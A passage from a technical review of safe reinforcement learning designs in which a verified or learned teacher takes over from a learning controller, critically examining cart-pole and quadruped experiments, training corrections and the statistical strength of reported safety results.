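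The batch formula can add to this on the cart-pole. Throughout a takeover, all 512 steps in each batch are the teacher's, so the updates contain no worse actions for comparison. The simulated quadruped's batches always include at least 481 of the student's own steps, but these come from the self-learning space and provide little direct information about the buffer zone.

The SeC-Learning Machine is better off in this respect. It corrects actions only once the teacher takes over, so the student's last action before the takeover stays in the buffer. The teacher also keeps control for ten steps, which may carry the plant well into the region where the student normally acts. The critic can then compare the two controllers' actions in similar states. The student has also trained in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, so the critic may already have trained on bad actions near the limits.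 However, further training on the teacher's steps could gradually overwrite what it learned from them.

The fixed controller gives the SeC student some protection even when the critic is wrong. With the pole at 0.13 rad and an a_max of 5, the student's total force lies between 4 and 14 newtons whatever the network outputs. By the simplified model, 1.5 newtons is enough to stop the pole's fall from speeding up, so even the worst possible output helps. With an a_max of 10, the total could be as low as −1 newton, and the pole would fall faster. The protection therefore depends on a_max, which Cao and colleagues don't report. The cart-pole student in Real-DRL lacks this protection.

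Both designs also benefit from a reward that reflects progress at every step. A student penalized only for falling would learn almost nothing about falls, because the teacher prevents them. With the envelope reward, the critic learns from the student's own steps that moving outwards is worse than moving inwards, and a network may well extend this pattern to the buffer zone. The low discount factor also helps, because an error in the critic's estimate ten steps ahead affects the current estimate at only 35% of its size. However, errors in the same direction at every step can add up to ten times the size of a single error.

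Twin delayed DDPG, one of the algorithms that Mao and colleagues list as suitable, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, so the actor is less likely to follow an overestimate. Their real quadruped and both students in the SeC-Learning Machine used plain DDPG, which has one critic. Some other methods of learning from takeovers correct explicitly for the missing actions, but neither of these designs does.

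The size of the errors in practice is an open question. Mao and colleagues found that the teacher's data sped up training on the cart-pole, so the benefit there probably outweighed the harm. They could easily measure the errors directly in their simulator by starting the plant at many points in the buffer zone, letting the student act without the teacher, and comparing the returns with the critic's estimates.

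## Other teachers and other ways to learn from a takeover

In Real-DRL, a physics-based controller takes over and the student trains on that controller's actions. Other designs keep the takeover but use a different teacher, such as a second neural network or a person with a foot pedal, or change how the student learns from the takeover. Few of them have a safety proof.

### Neural Simplex: training on what the network would have done

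Neural Simplex's decision module simulates the plant for one step with the network's proposed action before the action reaches the real plant. If the resulting state lies outside the backup's recoverable region, the backup takes over. Phan and colleagues call such an action unrecoverable.

Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 0.2 m to stop. It must also stay 0.2 m away from obstacles, and the designers add 0.01 m for blind spots between its distance sensors. At top speed, the backup takes over if the network's next action would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The backup stops the rover, turns it to a random safe heading and drives until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away before the network resumes. The gap between the two distances prevents the rapid switching that Real-DRL's single boundary allows. For a pendulum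 and an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues instead simulate the network's next several steps and return control to it once none of those steps would trigger another takeover.

The network retrains while the backup is in control. At each step the network still proposes an action, but the plant does not carry it out. A model predicts the state that action would have led to, and the algorithm stores the action, the predicted state and a reward in the replay buffer, which never includes the backup's actions. An unrecoverable action gets a large penalty (−20,000 for the rover, compared with +10,000 for reaching the target).

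These simulated records fill a gap in Real-DRL's data from the buffer zone, where the critic is trained only on the teacher's actions. But they are only as accurate as the one-step prediction. The plant in the case studies was simulated, so the predictions were presumably exact, which they would not be for a robot slipping on ice. Real-DRL's teacher also has a model of the plant and could supply similar predictions, though Mao and colleagues don't use it that way.

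The rover's network first trained for five million steps in a field of twelve fixed obstacles. Phan and colleagues then ran the full system from 10,000 random starting points. The backup took over in 456 of these runs and was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. They tested the network by itself, without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points at several stages:

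| Retraining updates | Ended in an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because takeovers concentrate the updates on situations the rover gets into and handles badly.

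The artificial pancreas delivers insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, whose blood glucose must stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L. No controller can remove insulin already delivered, so the backup can only switch the pump off, and must do so early. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the network, which then needed the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When run without the backup from 1,000 starting states, the network reached an unrecoverable state every time before retraining and never afterwards. They list only 61 updates for this improvement, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that should each have produced at least one.

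### How a student comes to depend on rescue

Phan and colleagues also tested what happens when a network does train on its backup's actions. They used a simulated pendulum and two learning algorithms, DDPG and an on-policy algorithm called TRPO, and trained each network for a million steps in one of two ways:

- **Replacement.** The backup's action replaced every unrecoverable action, both on the pendulum and in the training data, and the run continued.
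- **Penalty.** The algorithm stored the unrecoverable action with a penalty. The backup then brought the run to a safe end, and its actions did not enter the training data.

In tests without the backup, the networks trained by replacement produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The networks trained with penalties completed all 500 steps in every run without producing one. Using random recoverable actions as replacements, instead of the backup's actions, did not help.

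When a network is trained by replacement, its training data don't include the results of its own mistakes. States near the limit are also overvalued, because the returns that follow them include the backup's rescue. The network can do well throughout training by letting the pendulum drift to the limit, where the backup brings it back.

This is a reason for concern about the SeC-Learning Machine and Real-DRL, which also store the teacher's actions and let the run continue, but their students won't necessarily fail in the same way. The experiment changed both the penalty and whether the run ended early, so it can't show which of them mattered. The step-by-step reward in both systems also discourages the student from drifting to the limit. A declining activation ratio is some evidence that the student doesn't depend on the teacher, but a test with the teacher switched off is more direct.

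### SafeExplorer: correcting the gradient

Takeovers cause a further problem for on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO makes actions more likely if high returns followed them and less likely otherwise, and it assumes that the policy in training chose every action. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction for runs in which a recovery controller chose some of the actions.

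Let π_θ be the student's policy, with network weights θ, and let μ be the recovery controller. The probability of a whole run τ is a product:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t} P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\prod_{t\,\in\,\text{student}} \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t\,\in\,\text{recovery}} \mu(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the student's terms contain θ, so all the others vanish when the algorithm differentiates with respect to θ. The gradient of the expected return J_mix is then

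$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{student}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\, r(\tau)\Big]$$

where r(τ) is the return of the whole run, including the steps under recovery. The algorithm therefore skips the recovery controller's actions when it adjusts the policy, but still counts their consequences.

Importance sampling, the more common correction, weights each step by the student's probability of taking the action divided by the recovery controller's. A controller that always gives the same action in the same state has no probability density, so the method fails for most conventional controllers, including the teacher in Real-DRL. Real-DRL is off-policy and needs neither correction.

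J_mix is the return with rescue available. A student that maximises it may still rely on rescue, and an unbiased gradient does nothing to prevent that. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference between J_mix and J, the student's return by itself:

$$|J - J_{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta$$

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step and β is the share of time the student would spend outside the safe region without help. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if β is below 1%.

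Other parts of SafeExplorer discourage dependence more directly. The student earns no task reward during a recovery. If the recovery controller brings the robot back after k steps, the critic's target at the moment of takeover is γᵏ times the value of the state where the student resumes. With γ = 0.99, a successful 20-step recovery reduces that value by 18%, which penalizes recoveries when the task reward is positive. If the recovery fails, the target is a discounted penalty for falling. SafeExplorer also trains the student to imitate the recovery controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

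The experiments used ten training runs on each of three simulated robots: HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a plane), Ant (a four-legged robot) and a model of the Unitree Go1 quadruped. The recovery controller was a network trained separately beforehand to make the robot stand and steady itself. The right-hand column of the table also includes the falls from that earlier training, all assigned to a single run.

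| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255× | 21× |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43× | 2.0× |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21× | 2.8× |

SafeExplorer's final reward matched or exceeded PPO's on all three. The right-hand column is the fairer comparison for someone who starts with no recovery controller, although several students could share one. On Ant, CPO, which limits the expected number of falls instead of using takeovers, had about as many falls as SafeExplorer (838) but less than half its reward.

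On Ant, the full method reached the target reward in all ten runs, while every version without the selective imitation reached it in at most two of ten, so the mathematical correction does not explain most of the success there. On HalfCheetah, the corrected gradient with an ordinary learned critic got the lowest reward of any version. The correction seems to help mainly in combination with the other parts.

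How much the student depended on the recovery controller also varied between robots. With the controller switched off, the Ant student kept a high reward and fell 90 times in the evaluation, compared with 939 for PPO. The Go1 student did worse without the controller, which was still active about 5% of the time after 16 million steps. Daneshmand and colleagues regard the controller as a permanent fallback.

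### A learned teacher and a moving threshold

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, train a student to change lanes on a simulated highway. Their teacher is a network that learned to drive in a simpler environment, with no task reward, only a bonus for moving. They describe it as a source of sensible habits and don't assume that it drives well in the new environment.

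A safety cost c measures how closely the car follows or precedes others. With d the distance to the other car and v the student's speed,

$$c = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{d}{1.2\,v}\right)$$

At 21 m/s, the cost is zero beyond 25 metres and 0.5 at 12.6 metres. The teacher takes over when the previous step's cost exceeds a threshold τ and drives until the episode ends. After each epoch of 4,000 steps, the threshold changes according to the recent intervention rate r̂, the share of steps under the teacher's control:

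$$\tau \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\tau + \kappa\,(r^* - \hat r),\; 0,\; \tau_{\max}\big)$$

The step size κ is 0.5, and a reference rate r\* of 0.05 worked best. With these values, the threshold falls by 0.1 if the teacher drives 25% of the time, so takeovers start earlier, and rises by 0.02 if it drives 1% of the time.

This rule pushes the intervention rate away from r\*. A high rate lowers the threshold, which leads to more takeovers and an even higher rate, while a low rate has the opposite effect. A student that learns slowly could end up with a teacher that takes over at the slightest cost and leaves it almost no practice. This did not happen in the experiments, where the rate fell during training. But a successful student loses protection. Fifty epochs at a 1% rate would raise τ by 1, the largest value the cost can take, and the teacher would then never intervene unless τ_max kept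 τ lower. Real-DRL's boundary, by contrast, does not move when the student improves.

The teacher's steps go into a separate buffer, as in Real-DRL, but their share of each batch depends on the intervention rate rather than the current state. The critic's target also includes a penalty for actions the teacher would be unlikely to choose. The penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the action and grows when the student violates its safety constraint. Another weight reduces the influence of teacher actions that the student would rarely choose.

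After 500,000 training steps, the student crashed in 1 to 2% of test episodes, depending on traffic density. PPO with a safety constraint and no teacher crashed in 5 to 6%. The student also did better than its teacher. In medium traffic, both crashed in 1% of episodes, but the student drove faster, at 21.8 m/s compared with 18.8 m/s, and had less than half the teacher's safety cost. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from a Los Angeles motorway around the car, the student's crash rate rose to 9%, compared with 15% for constrained PPO.

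Takeovers alone did not help. A version with a fixed intervention setting and no teacher penalty or weighting crashed in 34 to 39% of episodes, while a constrained off-policy method with no teacher crashed in 6 to 9%. This may be because a student gets little practice at what comes after a close call when the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode.

Huang and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee. They prove a bound on how far the return of the combined student and teacher can differ from the teacher's own, but the bound is very loose. With their γ of 0.99 and five possible actions, it is informative only if takeovers remove more than 99.4% of the average difference between the two policies. Even a tight bound would only show that the combined return is close to that of a teacher that sometimes crashes.

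### When the takeover is the only signal

A simpler way to learn from takeovers is to give the student a reward of −1 whenever one happens and 0 otherwise. This needs no record of what the teacher did, so it works even if the teacher is a person with an emergency stop button. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses when this reward is enough to learn a task.

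They describe a policy by the share of time d(s, a) that it spends in each state and action, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s, a) is the probability of an intervention, the policy's intervention rate is

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The possible values of d form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. The intervention rate is linear in d, so the policies that minimise it make up one face of the polytope, which may be a single corner or much larger. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the student deviates from the best action, the face is a corner and avoiding interventions solves the task. But if the supervisor intervenes only for one bad action in one state, nearly every policy avoids interventions, including useless ones.

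Their example is a simulated lunar lander, whose supervisor intervenes when it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method, RLIF, learns only to avoid interventions, and its lander does so by staying away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a prior policy π₀ that already has some idea of the task. Their method, RIFT, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)$$

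where D_KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ and ω sets the strength of the penalty. The RIFT lander lands. In two other simulated tasks as well, RLIF did well when the supervisor intervened at small mistakes and got worse as the supervisor became more tolerant, while RIFT kept improving on its prior policy. RIFT depends on that prior containing real knowledge of the task. When Pronovost and colleagues gave it a prior trained on interventions alone, which succeeded nearly half the time, further training barely changed the success rate. All the supervisors were simulated experts, so the experiments don't test how consistently people intervene.

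A takeover at a safety limit doesn't show how well the student does the task inside the limits. This matters little for a cart-pole, where staying inside the limits is most of the task. But a robot that has to reach a waypoint might stay safe by not moving, so its reward must also include progress. An emergency stop works only if stopping is safe, as it is for a slow robot arm but not for a robot in mid-stride.

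### People and robots as teachers

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a real robot arm with a 16-joint hand. An operator takes over by pressing a pedal and moves the hand with a sensor glove. The operator's commands go into the training data, and the pedal presses also provide labels for a network that predicts whether a takeover will happen at the next step. The student's actor receives a penalty when the predicted probability is high, so it can learn to avoid risky states before the operator has to act. The critic does not use the prediction, because the prediction reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger.

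With the pedal disabled, the student picked up a LEGO piece in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 23 for a method that learned from takeovers without the prediction. Across five tasks, the improvement was between 15 and 30 percentage points. On every task, the method without the prediction came within one trial of a method that had no takeovers, so the operator's corrections added little to final success as ordinary training data. Yin and colleagues trained each method once per task with a single operator, who knew which method was running.

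*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the operator's work with two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and the other carries out a programmed plan based on camera estimates of where objects are. A scheduler learns when to use each helper and when to leave the student in control. A scheduler that favors a reliable helper might never detect that the student has improved, so the system regularly forces a period without help. These periods become longer if the student makes enough progress along the demonstrated path several times in a row.

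Across five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the average success rate was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for the best alternatives. People controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, but the helpers and people together controlled it for 56%, so a low rate of human takeover does not mean the student has become independent. Lin and colleagues also tracked the student's share of control on one task, moving a ring, where it rose from 36% to 91% as the student's own success rate rose from zero to 88%. They did not test how much of this improvement came from the periods without help.

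The teacher can also protect the student physically. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot arm to support a small humanoid while it learns. The arm protects the humanoid from falls, adjusts the amount of help, detects failures and resets the humanoid for the next attempt. The system was used to fine-tune a walking policy to follow a commanded speed more precisely, and to teach the humanoid a swing-up movement from scratch. Because the arm acts on the humanoid's body instead of replacing its commands, the student's own actions remain in the data even when they would have led to a fall. However, a supported body moves differently from a free one, so the student can come to rely on the support unless the arm gradually withdraws it.

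### What an unverified teacher can and cannot assure

| Design | Teacher | What a takeover adds to training | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-DRL | Controller from a physical model | The teacher's actions and rewards | Conditional proof |
| Phan and colleagues | Certified backup | Predicted results of the network's own actions | Conditional proof |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | Pretrained network | Consequences for the return, and successful recoveries to imitate | Measured falls |
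| Huang and colleagues | Network from a simpler task | The teacher's actions, weighted by how likely the student is to choose them | Measured crashes |
| Pronovost and colleagues | Supervisor with a stop button | A reward of −1 | The supervisor's judgement |
| Yin and colleagues | Human operator | The operator's actions and a prediction of risk | The operator's judgement |
| Lin and colleagues | Automatic helpers and an operator | The helpers' and operator's actions | The operator's judgement |

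An unverified teacher can cause falls. On Ant, 8.7% of SafeExplorer's recoveries ended in a fall. If all 866 falls happened during recoveries, each training run contained about 10,000 takeovers, and even a teacher that succeeds 99.9% of the time would let the robot fall about ten times. A poor teacher can be worse than none. With weak recovery controllers on Walker2D, another simulated robot, Daneshmand and colleagues saw about three times as many falls as with plain PPO. They recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before any student trains with it.

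Such a measurement takes many trials. Engineers need about 3,000 takeovers without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a teacher fails in fewer than one takeover in a thousand. The result also applies only to the kinds of states in the test, and a student that keeps learning will reach new ones. A proof covers every state that meets its assumptions, and engineers can check those assumptions in advance. This advantage is smaller in practice, since most of the settings published for Real-DRL don't meet the conditions of its theorem.

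For some tasks, no verified teacher is available. Engineers have usable equations of motion for a cart-pole and, more roughly, for the body of a quadruped, but nothing comparable for a towel, fingers slipping on a LEGO piece or the decisions of other drivers. A learned or human teacher can still help with these tasks. Where a rough model exists, engineers could also use a learned teacher for routine corrections and a verified controller as a backup that acts only if the learned teacher fails.

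## Cart-pole experiments: what each part contributes

The designers used the cart-pole to compare the full architecture with versions that lack one or more of its parts. The task is to bring the cart to the centre of its track and keep it there with the pole upright, without breaking the limits on position and angle. None of these experiments involved a physical cart-pole. The "real plant" is itself a simulator from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. The settings differ between systems:

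| System | Position limit | Angle limit | Maximum force | Steps per second | Steps per episode | Student at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeC-Learning Machine | 0.9 m | 0.8 rad | 30 N | 30 | up to 1,500 | Pre-trained |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 1 m | 0.8 rad | 40 N | 30 | 1,000 | Pre-trained |
| Real-DRL | 1 m | 1 rad | 50 N | 50 | 1,000 | Untrained |

The SeC-Learning Machine and Runtime Learning Machine experiments imitate the gap between a simulator and reality by giving the cart-pole a friction that the student did not encounter in pre-training. Real-DRL randomly disturbs the friction, and both Real-DRL and the Runtime Learning Machine add random disturbances to the student's commands.

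The simulated cart-pole is an easier test for the teacher than a physical one would be. OpenAI Gym's simulator uses the same equations of motion as the teacher's model, so most of the mismatch comes from friction and from freezing the model at takeover. The disturbances to the student's commands stop affecting the plant once the teacher takes over. The simulator can also pause the pole's fall while the solver computes a gain, which is impossible with a real pole.

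### The full system and no system at all

Cao and colleagues pre-trained their student with random forces and random friction, then moved it to a plant whose friction lay outside the training range, which they don't give. They list a cart friction coefficient of 18 but don't specify its unit or whether it applies to the pre-training or the plant. It can't be the usual ratio of friction to weight, because friction would then be about 206 newtons and the motor could not move the cart. It may mean 18 newtons for each metre per second of speed. The teacher's model has no friction, so in that case the mismatch from the cart's speed alone would be nearly three times what the teacher's safety proof allows. If the plant had this friction, the experiment tested the teacher outside the conditions of its proof.

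They compared three controllers on this plant:

- the pre-trained policy, with no further training
- the same policy as it continued to learn without a teacher
- the full SeC-Learning Machine

Cao and colleagues tested the two learning controllers after two, three, four and five episodes, from three starting states each time. Five episodes are at most 250 seconds of practice. They report that the full system never left the safety envelope, while both of the others did.

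This result appears only in phase plots, which trace the plant's path through two of its four state variables. The paper doesn't give the number of violations or how far the plant went beyond the envelope. Leaving the envelope is much less serious than breaking the limits of 0.9 m and 0.8 rad, since the envelope covers only part of the safety set.

A phase plot of position and angle can't show whether the plant is inside the envelope, because that also depends on the velocities. With the cart at rest in the centre, a pole leaning by 0.1 rad is well inside the envelope if it is still and well outside if it is falling at 0.6 rad/s, but both states appear as the same point on the plot. A plot of the envelope value over time would show whether the plant is inside.

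The full system completed twelve runs without a failure. Even if the runs were independent and the starting states random, a failure rate as high as 22% would be consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

Testing this early in training is a sensible way to examine the claim of lifetime safety. After only two episodes, the student has had little time to adapt to the new friction, so the full system's safety must come mostly from the teacher. For the same reason, we can learn little from the phase plots about whether the student learns from the teacher.

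Cao and colleagues conclude from a plot of reward during training, over five random seeds, that training was faster and more stable with the teacher than without. But the plot only compares training with the whole system to training with none of it, and the teacher could have raised the reward in several ways. Its actions may have been useful training data. It may also have prevented episodes from ending early, giving the student more practice per episode. And if the plotted reward includes the steps under the teacher's control, the curve could be higher even if the student had learned nothing.

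### A backup that neither adapts nor teaches

*Runtime Learning Machine* adds an intermediate comparison in an experiment with five controllers. Four are students, with or without a fixed linear controller under the network, and with either no backup or a simple one. The simple backup is the teacher without its recomputed control law or its corrections to the training data. The fifth controller is the full system.

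The tests covered episode 1 from two starting states, and episodes 5, 10, 15 and 20 from three each. According to the paper, only the full system kept the cart-pole within its limits throughout. The plots of position and angle are enough to check this, because the limits apply only to those two quantities.

The simple backup lacks two features, and the lack of either could explain its failures. In episode 1, though, the corrected data have had little time to change the student, so a difference that early probably comes from the teacher's control law. This is some evidence that recomputing the control law matters even on a cart-pole, where the model changes only with the plant's state.

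The strength of this evidence depends on how good the fixed backup was. The paper describes it only as the teacher with two features disabled, without giving the state for which its gain was computed. A gain designed for an upright pole produces too little force at large angles, but an engineer limited to one fixed gain could design it for a range of angles. The paper also presents this backup as equivalent to Neural Simplex, although Neural Simplex retrains its network during takeovers. Repeating the experiment would be difficult because the paper gives two different force limits for the teacher, 20 and 40 newtons.

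### Training with and without the teacher's steps

Mao and colleagues tested the effect of the teacher's data more directly. They trained one student on both its own steps and the teacher's, and a second student only on its own. The second student had a single buffer with room for 200,000 steps, the same as the first student's two buffers combined. The researchers report faster convergence, more stable learning and higher reward with the teacher's data. Their evidence is again a plot, which shows rewards averaged over five random starting states with 95% confidence bands.

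This comparison comes closer than Cao and colleagues' to isolating the value of the teacher's data, but the student with that data also used the safety-informed sampling formula, which increases the teacher's share of a batch as the plant moves outwards. A student that drew uniformly from all the steps, its own and the teacher's, would separate the effect of the data from that of the formula. Mao and colleagues trained such a student for their sampling experiment but compare it only with the full system.

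*Runtime Learning Machine* reports a cleaner version of this test. Its student has one buffer and always samples uniformly, so switching off the teacher's corrections leaves the sampling unchanged. The paper reports that with the corrections, the student learned faster and more stably and earned larger rewards. This result is also shown only in a plot, but together the two experiments make it fairly likely that the teacher's data help on this task.

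It is less clear that they make the student safer, because of how the reward adds up. In Real-DRL, the student's reward at each step is the fall in a value E(s), which measures the plant's distance from the centre, minus a penalty for force. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate values of E cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_t = E(s_0) - E(s_T) - 0.015\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_t^2$$

Only the first and last states contribute to the safety part of the sum. If two runs start and end in the same states and have the same total penalty, they have the same return, even if one swings out almost to the limit on the way.

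The penalty can also be much larger than the safety part. The published matrix gives E a value of about 131 when the cart is at rest 0.7 m from the centre with its pole leaning 0.7 rad in the same direction, so bringing the system from there to the centre adds about that much to the return. If the formula takes force in newtons, a typical force of 10 newtons subtracts 1.5 per step, or 1,500 over an episode. In that case, a higher reward could mainly mean that the student pushes more gently.

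The plotted measure is also ambiguous. Mao and colleagues divide the episode's return by the number of steps the student controlled, but their definition doesn't specify whether the return includes the teacher's steps. If it does, the average is distorted. For example, if every step earns −1 and the teacher controls 400 of the 1,000 steps, the result is −1,000/600, or about −1.67, although no step was worse than −1. If the return includes only the student's steps, this distortion disappears, and so does the exact cancellation above. Counting takeovers, or failures with the teacher switched off, would measure safety more directly.

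### Rare conditions and the sampling formula

The test of safety-informed sampling examines the student by itself. Mao and colleagues built a training environment in which 90% of the cases resembled the student's pre-training and 10% were a corner case that differed greatly from it. (The student was apparently pre-trained, although they describe the cart-pole student elsewhere as learning from scratch.) One student trained with two buffers and the sampling formula, and the other with one shared buffer and uniform sampling. Once training had converged, they switched off the teacher and tested both students in the corner case, from five random starting states inside the self-learning space.

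They report that the student with the sampling formula was significantly safer. As in the other experiments, they show phase plots and reward curves but do not give the number of runs in which either student broke a limit.

The formula doesn't account for which steps come from the corner case, so it can favour them only if the teacher takes over more often there. As an invented example, suppose the corner case makes up 10% of 10,000 steps, and the teacher controls 20% of the steps in the corner case and 2% elsewhere. The teacher's buffer would then receive 200 steps from the corner case and 180 from ordinary conditions. Corner-case steps would make up 53% of that buffer, so a batch drawn from it would contain about five times as many of them as a batch drawn uniformly from all steps.

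The experiment is good evidence that this kind of rebalancing can help, since both students had access to the teacher's data and were tested without the teacher. But it doesn't show that the batch has to depend on the plant's current state. Drawing a fixed half of every batch from the teacher's buffer would be simpler and would also overrepresent the corner case. Comparing the formula with this fixed share would test whether the dependence on state, which is the new part, makes a difference. Both students had also trained in the corner case before the test, so the result applies only to conditions that are rare in training but not absent from it.

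### Fewer takeovers, and the student by itself

Mao and colleagues plot the teacher's activation ratio over 100 episodes and report that the teacher was rarely active after episode 50, or about 17 minutes of practice at 50 steps a second. *Runtime Learning Machine* reports that its teacher was seldom active by episode 20, or about 11 minutes at 30 steps a second. Its student had the advantage of pre-training and a fixed linear controller. Neither paper's text gives the ratio as a number.

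The declining ratio shows that the student got better at staying in the self-learning space, but not that it learned this from the teacher, because any student that learns to balance a pole will need fewer takeovers. Comparing this ratio with the one for the student that trained only on its own steps would show how much the teacher's data contributed.

Mao and colleagues also tested the student without the teacher in episodes 5 and 50, running it for 1,000 steps from each of five random starting states. By episode 5, the student already kept the plant within the safety limits, and by episode 50 it moved the plant towards the centre faster and got it much closer to the goal. They interpret this as the student learning safety first and then performance.

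On the cart-pole, we can't really tell two stages from one gradual improvement, because safety and performance are nearly the same thing here. The limits are distances from the centre, the goal is the centre, and the reward is for moving towards it. A student that gets steadily better at this single task will first stay within 1 m and later within a few centimetres. The distinction would be clearer in a task where performing well means operating the plant closer to a limit, such as driving quickly around a bend.

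The activation ratio measures how often the plant leaves the self-learning space, not how often the teacher prevents an accident. The test in episode 5 shows why this matters. The teacher takes over well before the plant reaches a limit, so if the student could already stay within the limits by itself after five episodes, many of the takeovers between episodes 5 and 50 may have been unnecessary.

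The runs without the teacher are still the best evidence that the student doesn't learn to depend on the teacher's corrections, unlike the pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained on a backup controller's actions. The student's starting states came from the whole safety set, so some may have been in the buffer zone, where the student never acts during training. If the starting states were spread evenly over position and angle, about half would be in that zone.

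But five successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. *Runtime Learning Machine* reports a similar test, with ten starting states and 2,000 steps per run, in which its student stayed within the safety limits in episode 5 and within the smaller safety envelope in episode 20. Ten successes reduce the upper bound to 26%. Since the plant is a simulator, doing a thousand runs from the buffer zone and counting how many broke a limit would have taken little more than computing time.

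## Quadruped experiments: does the whole system work?

The cart-pole tests help isolate what each part of the architecture contributes, but they all ran in a simulator. The quadruped experiments include tests on a physical machine, the small four-legged Unitree A1. A longer test sends a newer robot, the Unitree Go2, across rough and icy ground, but only in simulation.

### Fifteen-second walks on a real robot

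Cao et al. and Mao et al. use almost the same set-up for the A1. The student first trains in a simulator, where it learns to walk at 0.6 m/s with its centre of mass 0.24 m above the floor. The simulator randomises delays and forces to narrow the sim-to-real gap. On the real robot, the commanded speed is 0.35 m/s and each episode is a 15-second walk.

Twenty episodes provide only 300 seconds of practice, or 9,000 control steps. A single episode in Cao and colleagues' pre-training can last up to 10,000 steps.

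Both papers describe the new speed as very different from the training speed, but the network's input is the tracking error, the difference between the robot's state and the commanded state. A robot that walks 0.1 m/s too fast therefore produces the same speed error under either command. The legs move differently at the lower speed, but the switch from a simulated robot to a real one is probably a bigger change for the student.

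The researchers compared three controllers on the robot:

- the pre-trained policy, with no further training
- the same policy after it continued to learn on the robot without a teacher
- the full system

Both papers report that only the full system kept the robot safe. Cao and colleagues tested the full system in its first episode, whereas the policy without a teacher had trained for 20 episodes. As in the early cart-pole tests, the student had hardly had time to adapt, because an episode yields 450 steps, fewer than one training batch of 512. They also plot the full system's height and speed in episodes 5, 10, 15 and 20.

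Neither paper's text specifies whether the other two controllers made the robot fall or only took it outside the permitted range. The difference matters, because the two papers set different limits:

| Quantity | Cao and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0 to 0.70 m/s | −0.25 to 0.95 m/s |
| Height | within 0.12 m of the command | within 0.12 m of the command |
| Heading (yaw) | within 0.2 rad | no limit |
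| Turning rate | within 0.3 rad/s | no limit |

A robot that accelerates to 0.8 m/s has failed by Cao and colleagues' 2024 limits but not by Mao and colleagues'. With the larger of Mao and colleagues' two values for η, their teacher takes over at 0.71 m/s, a speed Cao and colleagues would already count as unsafe. Cao and colleagues' plots leave out heading and turning rate, so they cover only two of the four limits.

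### One experiment or two

The two papers overlap too much to count as independent results. They use the same robot software, learning algorithm, network sizes, learning rate and batch size, and a desktop computer with the same processor and graphics card. Mao and colleagues also thank the 2024 paper's first author, Hongpeng Cao, for his help with the A1 experiment.

Part of the description also seems to come from earlier papers. For details of the A1 task, Mao and colleagues' appendix refers to Section 7.2, which covers that task in the 2024 paper but the Go2 in their own. In the same passage, they call the system "the runtime learning machine", the name of yet another system from the group.

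This shows that the group reused text, which is common, but it doesn't show that the group reused data. The full systems have different coordinators, teachers and replay buffers, so the two papers can't share runs of the full system if each paper reports tests of the design it describes. But the two controllers without a teacher don't use any of the parts that changed, so the same recordings of them could appear in both papers, and neither paper makes clear whether they do.

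A cautious reader would assume a single experimental set-up, probably with separate runs of the full system and possibly with shared runs of the comparison controllers. Mao and colleagues' tests with kicks and other disturbances are new. *Runtime Learning Machine* also lists two quadruped robots among its test systems, so it is worth checking for the same overlap there before counting experiments.

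### Walking without the teacher

Both groups also let the student walk without the teacher. Mao and colleagues switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20 and compared the robot's behaviour between the two. Cao and colleagues switched it off in episode 20 and compared the result with the student at the start. Both groups conclude from videos that the student learned to be safe within 300 seconds.

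Cao and colleagues compared a student that practised with a teacher to one that practised without. Both started from the same kind of pre-trained policy and had 20 episodes on the robot. Afterwards, only the student that had practised with a teacher walked safely without one. This is a fairly direct test of whether takeovers help a student learn on real hardware. The result also counts against the worry that the student comes to depend on the teacher's takeovers.
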